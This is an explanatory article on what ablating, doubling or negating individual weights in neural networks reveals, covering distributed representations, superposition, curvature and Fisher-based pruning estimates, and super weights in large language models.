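# What changing a single weight in a neural network does and does not reveal

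## Weights, activations and distributed representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Most of the numbers are weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and after training it stays the same whatever input the network receives. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can overwrite one of them, run the model again and compare the outputs. How much this reveals about what the weight is for depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

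### From one weight to a transformer

A network consists of simple units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. While the network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, its activation. Activations change from input to input, but the weights stay the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up, and a negative weight pushes it down.

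The receiving unit adds up these products from all its inputs. It then adds a bias, a trained constant that belongs to the unit itself, and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer the rule is

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x lists the incoming activations, W is the table (matrix) of weights with one row per receiving unit, and b lists the biases.

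Suppose a unit has three inputs, weights of 0.5, −3 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. If the incoming activations are 2, 0 and 1, the total is 1 + 0 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. The weight of −3 has no effect here because it multiplies zero. If the incoming activations are 1, 1 and 0, the total is 0.5 − 3 − 0.1 = −2.6, and the unit outputs 0. Setting the weight of −3 to zero would now raise the output to 0.4. Setting the weight of 0.5 to zero instead would leave the output at 0, because the total would only become more negative. Even in a single unit, the effect of changing a weight depends on the input and on the other weights.

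Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinearity at each position separately. A final matrix turns the result into a score for each possible next token.

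The residual stream connects the layers. It is a running vector at each position that equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by another weight matrix and adding the product to the stream. A weight in an MLP layer therefore usually links one dimension of the stream with one neuron. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons in the earlier layers for each dimension of the stream, and about 100 more in the later layers that read from it.

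### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Researchers compare a model before and after a change by its loss, the average error that training reduces. For language models, the loss is the cross-entropy on the next token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. It is measured in nats. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

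Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The model in the example has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to picking at random from four equally likely tokens each time.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the original model's prediction and q is the changed model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

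Changing a weight can produce a large KL divergence without changing the loss. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the change swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The loss at that position stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats. Over a whole text, better predictions in some places can also offset worse ones elsewhere in the total loss, whereas KL divergences cannot cancel because they are never negative.

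### Local and distributed codes

A weight would be easy to interpret if the network had one unit for each entity it represents. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

"Distributed Representations" (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) uses the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. A network with a local code would have a chimpanzee unit and could record the fact by strengthening that unit's connections. Someone who later found a strengthened weight could tell what it was for, and deleting it would not affect what the network knows about gorillas. In a distributed code, chimpanzees are a pattern over one group of units and onions a pattern over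 another, and the network records the fact through slight changes to many connections between the groups. Because the patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees overlap, the same changes also make the network more inclined to connect gorillas with onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further small changes can confine the fact to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

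No single connection holds the fact about onions. The slight weight changes add up for the pattern they are meant to support and mostly cancel for unrelated patterns, and each connection helps to store many patterns. Hinton and colleagues suggested reading an individual weight as a "microinference", a weak rule of thumb linking two small features of an item. Any pattern satisfies some of these rules and violates others. So a weight in such a network contributes something, but it may not correspond to any fact a person would state.

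A distributed code is attractive mainly because it can represent features more accurately with the same number of units. Suppose each unit covers a zone in a space of possible features and is on whenever the current feature falls inside that zone. As the feature moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time the line crosses a zone's border, so the number of crossings measures how finely the code can distinguish features. For n overlapping zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, Hinton and colleagues found this accuracy to be proportional to n × r^(k−1). Larger zones therefore make the code more accurate when k is greater than 1, even though each active unit then narrows down the feature less. In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

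This works only if the features present at any one time are few and well spread out. When many are close together, each zone contains several, and you can no longer tell from the pattern of active units which features are present.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of the term but commits firmly to none. It states more definitely that a network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which has one axis per unit. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In the standard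 illustration, which uses word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This suggests that gender and royalty each have their own direction.

In a local code, each feature's direction runs along the axis of a single unit. Directions can also run at an angle to the axes, and then each feature involves many units. Some features probably need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) discusses small networks trained on modular arithmetic that compute with circular representations, and a circle needs at least two dimensions.

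Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that activates for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle common property could explain the mixture, but the images that best activate the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report one in a small model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

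The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as each neighbouring feature at about 0.31 of full strength. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove a false signal of that size, provided that two features seldom occur together. Hinton and colleagues had found the same condition for their overlapping zones.

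The two ideas are related but not the same. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, separated two things the older term covers, composition and superposition. In the ape example, which is composition, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap because the animals share properties. The five features in two dimensions are an example of superposition and need not have anything in common.

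A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally frequent features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the lowest loss the model can reach is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If it fires for two, the lowest loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours the polysemantic neuron here, even without superposition.

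How far this holds for large models remains open. Elhage, Hume and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate superposed features. Sparse means that few units are needed for any one computation, which is not quite the same as each unit representing a single subject. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss neurons in general as unreadable.

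### Three questions about a weight

Someone who changes a weight and observes the output may be asking how much the weight matters (its importance), on which inputs it matters (its selectivity), or what it contributes on those inputs (its role). These questions are easy to confuse because the same experiment bears on all three.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and run the original and altered models on the same text. They measure the weight's importance by the change in average loss. They use the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token to find where the weight has an effect, then derive a short description of when it matters from the most affected passages.

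A weight's importance, measured by how much removing it raises the average loss, reveals very little about its selectivity. Removing one weight might raise the loss by 2 nats at one token in 100,000 and leave it unchanged elsewhere, while removing another raises it by 0.00002 nats at every token. Both removals raise the average loss by 0.00002 nats, although the first weight may be essential to some rare construction and the second may slightly adjust every prediction.

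Knowing the contexts in which a weight matters is not enough to determine what it does there. One weight that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined, in a small model trained on simple stories, matters mainly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice". This description is clear and testable, but it fits several possible roles. The weight might make an opening quotation mark more likely, make a full stop less likely, or restrain a neuron that would otherwise activate too strongly when somebody speaks. Checking which token probabilities rise and fall when the weight is changed narrows the possibilities, but several later layers may lie between the weight and those probabilities. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that explaining when a weight matters falls short of fully understanding it. Bricken and colleagues similarly ask for two accounts of a feature, one of when it is active and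 one of its effects later in the network.

People who ask what a weight means usually want to know its role, including what it takes in, what it acts on, and in which direction it pushes. This is clearest when we already understand the neurons at both ends of the connection. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues looked at the 25 weights that connect a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one for the same orientation, with one weight for each position in a five-by-five grid. The strongly positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and each has a simple role, because a piece of curve at that weight's position is evidence for the larger curve. We can describe the weights this way only because we know what the two neurons detect, which we could not learn from measuring the loss. Olah and colleagues point out that if each neuron had five unrelated meanings, every connection between them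 would amount to 25 connections that nobody could consider individually.

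## What zeroing, doubling and negating a weight measure

### The loss as a function of one weight

If we hold every number in a trained network fixed except one weight, the average loss depends only on that weight, and we can plot it as a curve against the weight's value. The trained value, w, gives one point on the curve. Zeroing, doubling and negating the weight give three more, at 0, 2w and −w.

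Close to the trained value, a parabola usually approximates the curve well. If we change the weight by δ, the loss changes by about

gδ + ½hδ²,

where g is the slope of the curve at the trained value (the gradient) and h is its curvature (the second derivative). Putting in the three changes gives:

| Change | δ | Estimated change in loss | At a minimum (g = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | −w | −gw + ½hw² | ½hw² |
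| Doubling | +w | gw + ½hw² | ½hw² |
| Negating | −2w | −2gw + 2hw² | 2hw² |

A network that has finished training is near a minimum of the loss, where g is zero. At that minimum, zeroing and doubling a weight raise the loss by the same amount, and negating it raises the loss four times as much. With w = 0.2 and h = 0.01, the increase is 0.0002 nats for zeroing or doubling and 0.0008 nats for negating.

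If zeroing a weight raises the average loss, the trained value works better than zero. But if the parabola holds, doubling the weight would raise the loss just as much. So the ablation measures how sensitive the loss is to a change equal to the weight's own size.

If the loss follows a parabola as the weight changes, negating the weight gives no new information, because the change in loss equals three times the change from zeroing plus the change from doubling, whatever g and h are. Negating is still useful as a check, since a measured change far from that sum shows that the curve is not a parabola over this range.

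The slope is rarely exactly zero. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, keep the gradient term because people often stop training early to avoid overfitting, which leaves no reason to assume convergence. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a small transformer whose training loss was still falling when training ended. A penalty on large weights also leaves a nonzero slope. If training minimises the loss plus ½λw², it stops where g = −λw. Zeroing the weight then changes the loss by ½hw² + λw², and doubling it changes the loss by ½hw² − λw². The doubling change minus the zeroing change is always 2gw, which shows the direction in which gradient descent on the loss alone would still move the weight, so this difference reflects training more than the weight's role.

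### What single inputs add

The average slope can be zero even when the slope on each input is not. Suppose w = 1 and the data consist of two inputs, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.3 and a curvature of 0.1 on both. Zeroing the weight changes the loss by −0.25 on the first input and +0.35 on the second. Doubling it changes the loss by +0.35 and −0.25. Both changes raise the average loss by 0.05, but on each input one raises the loss and the other lowers it. Measuring the loss on each input separately shows where the weight helps the prediction and where it hurts.

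Turner and colleagues found this mixture when they removed virtual weights from their transformer. Virtual weights are direct connections between features, which they calculated by multiplying the network's matrices together. A single virtual weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. Even when one clearly helped on average, it still hurt on some batches of 16,384 tokens.

Levin, Shu and colleagues had earlier used per-input slopes in *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2022) to look for the parameters behind an image classifier's mistakes. For each image, they took the absolute value of the loss gradient for every parameter. They used held-out images because a classifier trained to convergence has gradients near zero on its training data. (A language model cannot fit its training text so closely, since different tokens can follow the same words.) They averaged the gradients over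 each convolutional filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Then they subtracted the filter's mean over all images and divided by its standard deviation. This makes the score less a measure of importance and more one of selectivity, since a filter scores high if it matters more than usual for this image and low if it matters equally for every image.

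To test the scores, they zeroed filters in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images it had misclassified. Removing the 100 highest-scoring filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, 12% of them. Removing more corrected fewer, presumably because some of these filters were also needed for the right answer. Images with similar scores were often misclassified for the same reason. In one group, the network confused beagles and basset hounds in photographs that hid the dogs' legs or showed them from above. Leg length is a main difference between the breeds.

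These results are for whole filters, so they do not show that a single weight with a large gradient has a describable job. Using only the size of the gradient also discards its sign, which someone would need to decide whether to strengthen or weaken the weight.

### A neuron with two inputs

A very small example shows what the three changes do to a computation. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2), so the weight on x1 is 1 and the weight on x2 is −1. It outputs the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or zero if x1 is the smaller. Changing only the weight on x1 gives these outputs:

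| Input (x1, x2) | Original | Zeroed | Doubled | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the input (1, 2), all three experiments leave the output at zero. Anyone who tested only that input would conclude that the weight does nothing. On (2, 1), zeroing and doubling move the output in opposite directions, which shows that x1 excites the neuron.

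If neither input is ever negative, zeroing and negating the weight have the same effect. Zeroing turns the neuron into ReLU(−x2) and negating turns it into ReLU(−x1 − x2), both of which are always zero. Doubling gives ReLU(2x1 − x2), which is positive whenever x1 is more than half of x2. For the input (2, 3), the neuron now outputs 1 instead of 0. So zeroing shows which responses depend on the weight, while doubling can also create responses that the trained network never had.

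None of these results alone shows that this weight supplies one side of a comparison. We know it does because we can read both weights in the formula.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Testing weights one at a time takes a run over the data for every weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to rank all the weights in a network and delete the least useful ones, a procedure now known as pruning. To avoid the separate runs, they estimated each result from the curvature. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, that the loss was close to quadratic, and that deleting several weights costs the sum of the separate costs. The estimated cost of deleting weight k, which they called its saliency, is then

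s_k = ½ h_k w_k²,

the same ½hw² as in the table of changes. A single backward pass through the network, costing about as much as computing the gradient, gives the curvature for every weight at once.

They tried this on a network that read handwritten postcode digits. The network used the same weights at many positions in the image, so its 2,578 free parameters controlled about 100,000 connections, and deleting one weight cut nearly 40 connections on average. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the prediction diverged from the actual rise, partly because interactions between deleted weights mattered more and partly because the later deletions involved larger weights, for which a parabola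 is less accurate.

Ranking weights by size alone fails because changing a small weight can sharply increase the error. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1993) stressed that small weights can be necessary for low error. They also dropped the assumption that removing several weights increases the error by the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

Le Cun and colleagues also reported a case in which a layer's importance depended on the measure used. Guided by a chart of saliencies, they removed the whole second-to-last layer from a larger version of the network. Their loss, the mean squared error, rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before.

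### Fisher information

The curvature in *Optimal Brain Damage* depends on the correct answers in the data. Fisher information gives a similar number from the model's own predictions. For a weight w it is

F = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²,

where x runs over the inputs and y over the possible outputs, each weighted by the probability p(y|x) that the model gives it. F is large when a small change in the weight noticeably shifts the log-probabilities of outputs the model considers likely.

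Its main use here comes from its link with KL divergence, which Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, derive. For a small change δ, the divergence between the original and the changed predictions is approximately

½Fδ².

The KL divergence is always lowest at the weight's current value, whether or not training has finished, so its approximation has no slope term. Zeroing the weight and doubling it therefore each produce a divergence of about ½Fw².

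The same holds for each input separately. For small changes, KL divergence can show where a weight matters, which is how Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use it, but not the direction of its effect. Finding the direction requires a signed measurement, such as the change in the loss at a token.

Fisher information can also approximate the curvature of the loss. Theis and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, write the curvature of a cross-entropy loss as the mean squared gradient minus a second term. If the model's predicted probabilities match those in the data, the second term becomes the second derivative of a total probability, which is always 1, so the term is zero. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *EigenDamage*, justify using Fisher information this way through the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, another approximation to the curvature. For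 a well-fitted model, ½Fw² therefore estimates both the KL divergence and the rise in loss.

The estimate requires little computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) estimates F from the running record of squared gradients that some training algorithms already keep. Pruning an image classifier by the resulting scores worked slightly worse than pruning with a separately computed F, but much better than deleting weights at random. However, gradients recorded in training use the actual labels, so they give an estimate called the empirical Fisher. Berman and colleagues warn that it equals the true Fisher only when the model fits the data perfectly, and that it can otherwise be a poor guide to curvature.

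Both factors in ½Fw² matter. Berman and colleagues pruned a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer on two image datasets, without retraining. Ranking weights by F alone did worse than ranking them by size in three of the four combinations and no better in the fourth. On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, the transformer with half its parameters removed kept only 29% of its original accuracy when weights were ranked by F alone, but more than 94% with every ranking that combined curvature and size. Berman and colleagues describe F alone as the usual form of Fisher pruning, but the score in *Fishers for Free?* already includes w². That score ranks weights in the same order as √F × |w|, the simplest of Berman and colleagues' own scores.

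The effect of removing a weight depends on the weight's size as well as its sensitivity at the trained value. A weight of 0.001 can have a huge F and still be almost harmless to remove, because setting it to zero changes it by only 0.001.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

Zeroing a weight is a large change relative to its size, because it removes the whole weight. Laurent and colleagues note that the terms a parabolic approximation leaves out grow with the cube of the change. Negating moves the weight twice as far as zeroing, so the leading error can be eight times as large.

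The two-input neuron breaks this pattern. Suppose its loss on the input (2, 1) is ½(output − 1)², which is zero at the trained output of 1. Near the trained weight, the loss equals 2(w − 1)², where w is the weight on x1. Extending this parabola gives a loss of 2 after zeroing or doubling and 8 after negating. The actual loss is 2 after doubling but only 0.5 after zeroing or negating, because the neuron switches off when w falls to 0.5 and its output stays at 0 for all lower weights.

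Switching can also hide an effect completely. For the input (1, 2), the neuron is off, so a small change to the weight of −1 on x2 has no effect on the output, and both the gradient and the Fisher information are zero. But zeroing the weight turns the neuron on, with an output of ReLU(1) = 1. Estimates based on the gradient or Fisher information therefore miss a weight's effect on inputs where it keeps the neuron off. Turner and colleagues ran into this problem with connections into inactive features, and solved it by passing the changed total through the nonlinearity instead of relying on the slope.

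Saturation causes a different error. When a model is nearly certain, its probabilities barely respond to small changes. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of 0.99, and one weight adds 4 units to that token's lead in score. The Fisher estimate for removing that contribution is ½ × 0.99 × 0.01 × 4², or about 0.08 nats. The actual KL divergence is about 0.39 nats, because the probability falls to 0.64. Doubling the contribution gives a divergence of only 0.03 nats, because the probability is already close to 1. The parabola misses this roughly thirteenfold difference between removing and doubling the contribution, which is consistent with a weight that supports the prediction.

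Berman and colleagues offer some evidence on how often such cases matter. They compared two ways of scoring each weight during pruning, one using the Fisher information at its current value and the other averaging it over several points on the path to zero. The results were nearly identical in all four combinations of network and dataset. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the path method took more than four and a half days and the single-point method took 37 seconds. This suggests that curvature at the trained value is usually good enough for ranking weights in bulk, at least in networks of about half a million parameters or fewer. I would not extend this conclusion to the size of one weight's effect on one input, where a single neuron switching on or off can determine the result.

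### Zero as a reference value

People usually treat zeroing a weight as removal, which is reasonable for an ordinary connection because a network with that weight at zero computes the same thing as a network without the connection. But zero has no special effect on the loss. At a minimum of the loss, changing w to any value r raises the loss by about ½h(r − w)², whether or not r is zero. Zero is also not the neutral value for every parameter. If a parameter multiplies a whole signal, setting it to 1 leaves the signal unchanged, and setting it to zero deletes the signal.

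Zeroing even an ordinary weight removes both the connection's average contribution to the receiving unit and the part that varies with the input. Suppose the incoming activation is always close to 5, the weight is 0.4, and the receiving unit has a bias of −2. The connection adds about 2 on every input, and the bias cancels it. Setting the weight to zero lowers the unit's total by about 2 and may leave the unit inactive on every input. The loss might rise sharply, even though the connection supplied little more than a constant. Zeroing the weight and also raising the bias by 2 removes only the part that varies. Comparing the two results separates the effect of losing that variation from the effect of losing the constant.

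Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, checked whether the choice of zero affected their experiments. They damaged language models of about a billion parameters by zeroing a quarter or more of the weights in one matrix, then compared the resulting text with the speech of people with aphasia, a language impairment that brain damage can cause. For the check, they replaced three quarters or all of the weights in a matrix of one model, Gemma 3, with the mean of the whole matrix or of each weight's row or column.

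With the whole-matrix mean, KL divergence typically differed from the zeroed version's by only about 2%. With column means, the typical gap was about 55%, and the differences between text generated after damage to attention and after damage to MLP layers matched those seen with zeroing much less closely. Roll and colleagues conclude only that zero is not uniquely responsible for the size of the disturbance.

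The close match for the whole-matrix mean is not very surprising. Positive and negative weights nearly cancel in the average, and the replacement values together had only 0.2% of the magnitude of the weights they replaced, so using the mean was almost the same as zeroing the weights. The check also replaced large groups of weights, so it doesn't show how much the choice between zero and the mean would matter for a single weight that happens to carry a large constant. Roll and colleagues caution that removing parts of a model can put it in states that never occurred in training, and they treat the result as a stress test, not as a picture of what the missing part normally does.

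## How large the effects are in trained networks

### The ordinary case

Zeroing a single weight in a trained network usually has almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how much the loss changed when they zeroed individual weights sampled from the MLP layers of four small transformers. Two were dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero. The other two were weight-sparse, meaning training forced 98% or 99% of their weights to zero, and the sample from these models included only the remaining weights. Across the four models together, the effects ranged from below 10⁻⁶ to above 10⁻³ nats.

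Even the top of that range is small. A rise of 10⁻³ nats increases perplexity by 0.1%, and the sparse model that had learned Python code had an average loss of 2.34 nats before any ablation. Effects below 10⁻⁶ nats can't be distinguished from numerical noise. One neuron in the other sparse model had 86 nonzero input weights, and for 66 of them the effect of ablation was too small to measure.

The sparse models had a substantial group of weights with effects above 10⁻⁴ nats. The dense model with a matching architecture had few, and the sample from Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters, had none. This is probably because each weight contributes more when a network has fewer working weights. By the same reasoning, a typical weight in a model with billions of weights should have an even smaller effect, although these measurements did not include models that large.

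Pruning gives indirect evidence that many weights have little effect individually. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that 30–50% of the weights in large pretrained transformers can be removed without retraining. But pruning by size removes the smallest weights first, and setting a small weight to zero changes it less than setting a large one to zero.

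The largest weights are a harder test. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that zeroing 7,000 of the largest weights in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 6.08. This is a 0.07-nat increase in loss, or an average of about 10⁻⁵ nats for each weight removed.

### Super weights

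Yu and colleagues had deliberately excluded one weight from those 7,000. When they zeroed that weight alone, perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. This 214-fold increase corresponds to a rise in loss of 5.4 nats, thousands of times the largest effects in the small transformers. They summarize the increase as three orders of magnitude, but for this model it is a little over two. The model produced gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven sets of test questions fell from 70% to 35%. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

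Yu and colleagues call this a super weight, although some of the 7,000 were larger. They found it by following up on Sun and colleagues' observation that language models contain a few "massive activations", which are very large numbers that appear at the same place in the network, with the same size, whatever the input.

To see where such a number could come from, consider the last matrix in an MLP layer, the down projection, which writes the layer's result into the residual stream. Its output in dimension j is

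y_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … ,

where x_k is the activation of neuron k. Normally many terms contribute. If one activation x_k and the weight W_jk it meets are both far larger than the rest, their product swamps the other terms and y_j is roughly W_jk x_k. A single weight then produces almost the whole output in that dimension.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran one prompt through the model and recorded the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spiked in the same early layer. The input spike's position gives k and the output spike's position gives j, which together identify one weight. They set that weight to zero, looked for further spikes, and repeated this until the massive activations had mostly disappeared.

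Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. All of them were in down projections. Their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they say that super weights are always in an early layer. In the two chat or instruction-tuned models they mention, further training left the super weights at the same coordinates as in the original models.

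The massive activation lasts because a huge number written into one dimension of the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. In Llama-7B, the activation stayed the same size through the rest of the network. Zeroing the super weight reduced the activation by 75%, which is good evidence that the weight causes it.

Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight, then restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of what the model had lost. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, which reverses 0.5 nats of the 5.4-nat increase in loss, or about a tenth. The massive activation typically occurs at the first token of a text, but the super weight also contributes to the same dimension at every other token, and restoring the activation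 does not bring those contributions back.

Without its super weight, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, a full stop about five times and a comma about ten times, averaged over 500 prompts. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress very common words. But a model that has lost most of its information about the text may fall back on common words, in which case the shift reflects how the model fails more than what the weight normally does.

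Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increase usually improved accuracy slightly. At the best setting, average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B and from 74.05% to 74.09% in Mistral-7B. They chose the best factor using the same questions, so part of these gains may be luck. If the damage followed a parabola centred on the trained value, equal steps up and down would do equal damage. That does not seem to fit a weight whose removal destroys the model but which can be increased somewhat without harm.

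### Replications

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment on ten models. For five of them, they used coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues, although one of the five, Meta-Llama-3-8B, is not in the 2024 list of super weights. ARC-Easy consists of four-option school science questions, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
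| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Zeroing two weights together raised perplexity 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B, so Mistral-7B is the only case in the table where all the damage came from zeroing a single weight.

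Oddly, OLMo-7B still answered most of the questions correctly even though its perplexity became drastically worse. Subramanian and colleagues point to the scoring method, which takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so a model can assign very low probabilities to all four options and still rank the right one first. They also suggest that larger models have more capacity to spare, but Mistral-7B is about the same size and its accuracy fell to chance. The effect on OLMo-7B would therefore look moderate or total depending on whether only accuracy or only perplexity was measured.

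Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates for the other five models, so they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each instead. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in Gemma-2-9B and did not change measurably in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. They take this as a sign that not all language models have super weights.

The experiment shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, which fits the finding that Llama-7B has larger weights than its super weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and removing them was harmless. But the experiment does not really support the claim that these five models have no super weights. To show that, someone would have to search them by activation spikes, as Yu and colleagues did, and find that removing the candidates does no harm.

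Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tried the same kind of search on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. All the models had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights. Zeroing the candidates left the text coherent in every model except Qwen3-MoE, which began repeating fragments. The evidence is weak because it comes from a company blog post with a small test of 570 questions. Some spikes also remained after the candidates were zeroed. Wesel suspects these come from somewhere other than the down projection, so the search could have missed the weights responsible.

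Models also differ in how they respond to losing a whole channel, a single dimension of the activations. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B makes the model repeat the same tokens whatever the prompt. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowered its accuracy on a small set of maths problems. A channel involves many weights, so this doesn't settle whether Llama-3.1-8B has a super weight, but it suggests that some models depend on a single narrow pathway much more than others do.

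Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt, since Yu and colleagues had used only one. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Wesel, however, found that some spikes from a single prompt vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so more weights may produce reliable spikes than cause catastrophic damage when removed.

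### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting only these few important weights is an efficient way to teach a model something new. They trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy while freezing everything except a chosen set of between 100 and 8,192 weights. Accuracy fell from 60.65% in OLMo-1B and 73.3% in OLMo-7B to 25–26% in both, which is chance. Unfreezing the neighbouring entries in the matrix as well, for a total of up to about 36,900 weights, did not help.

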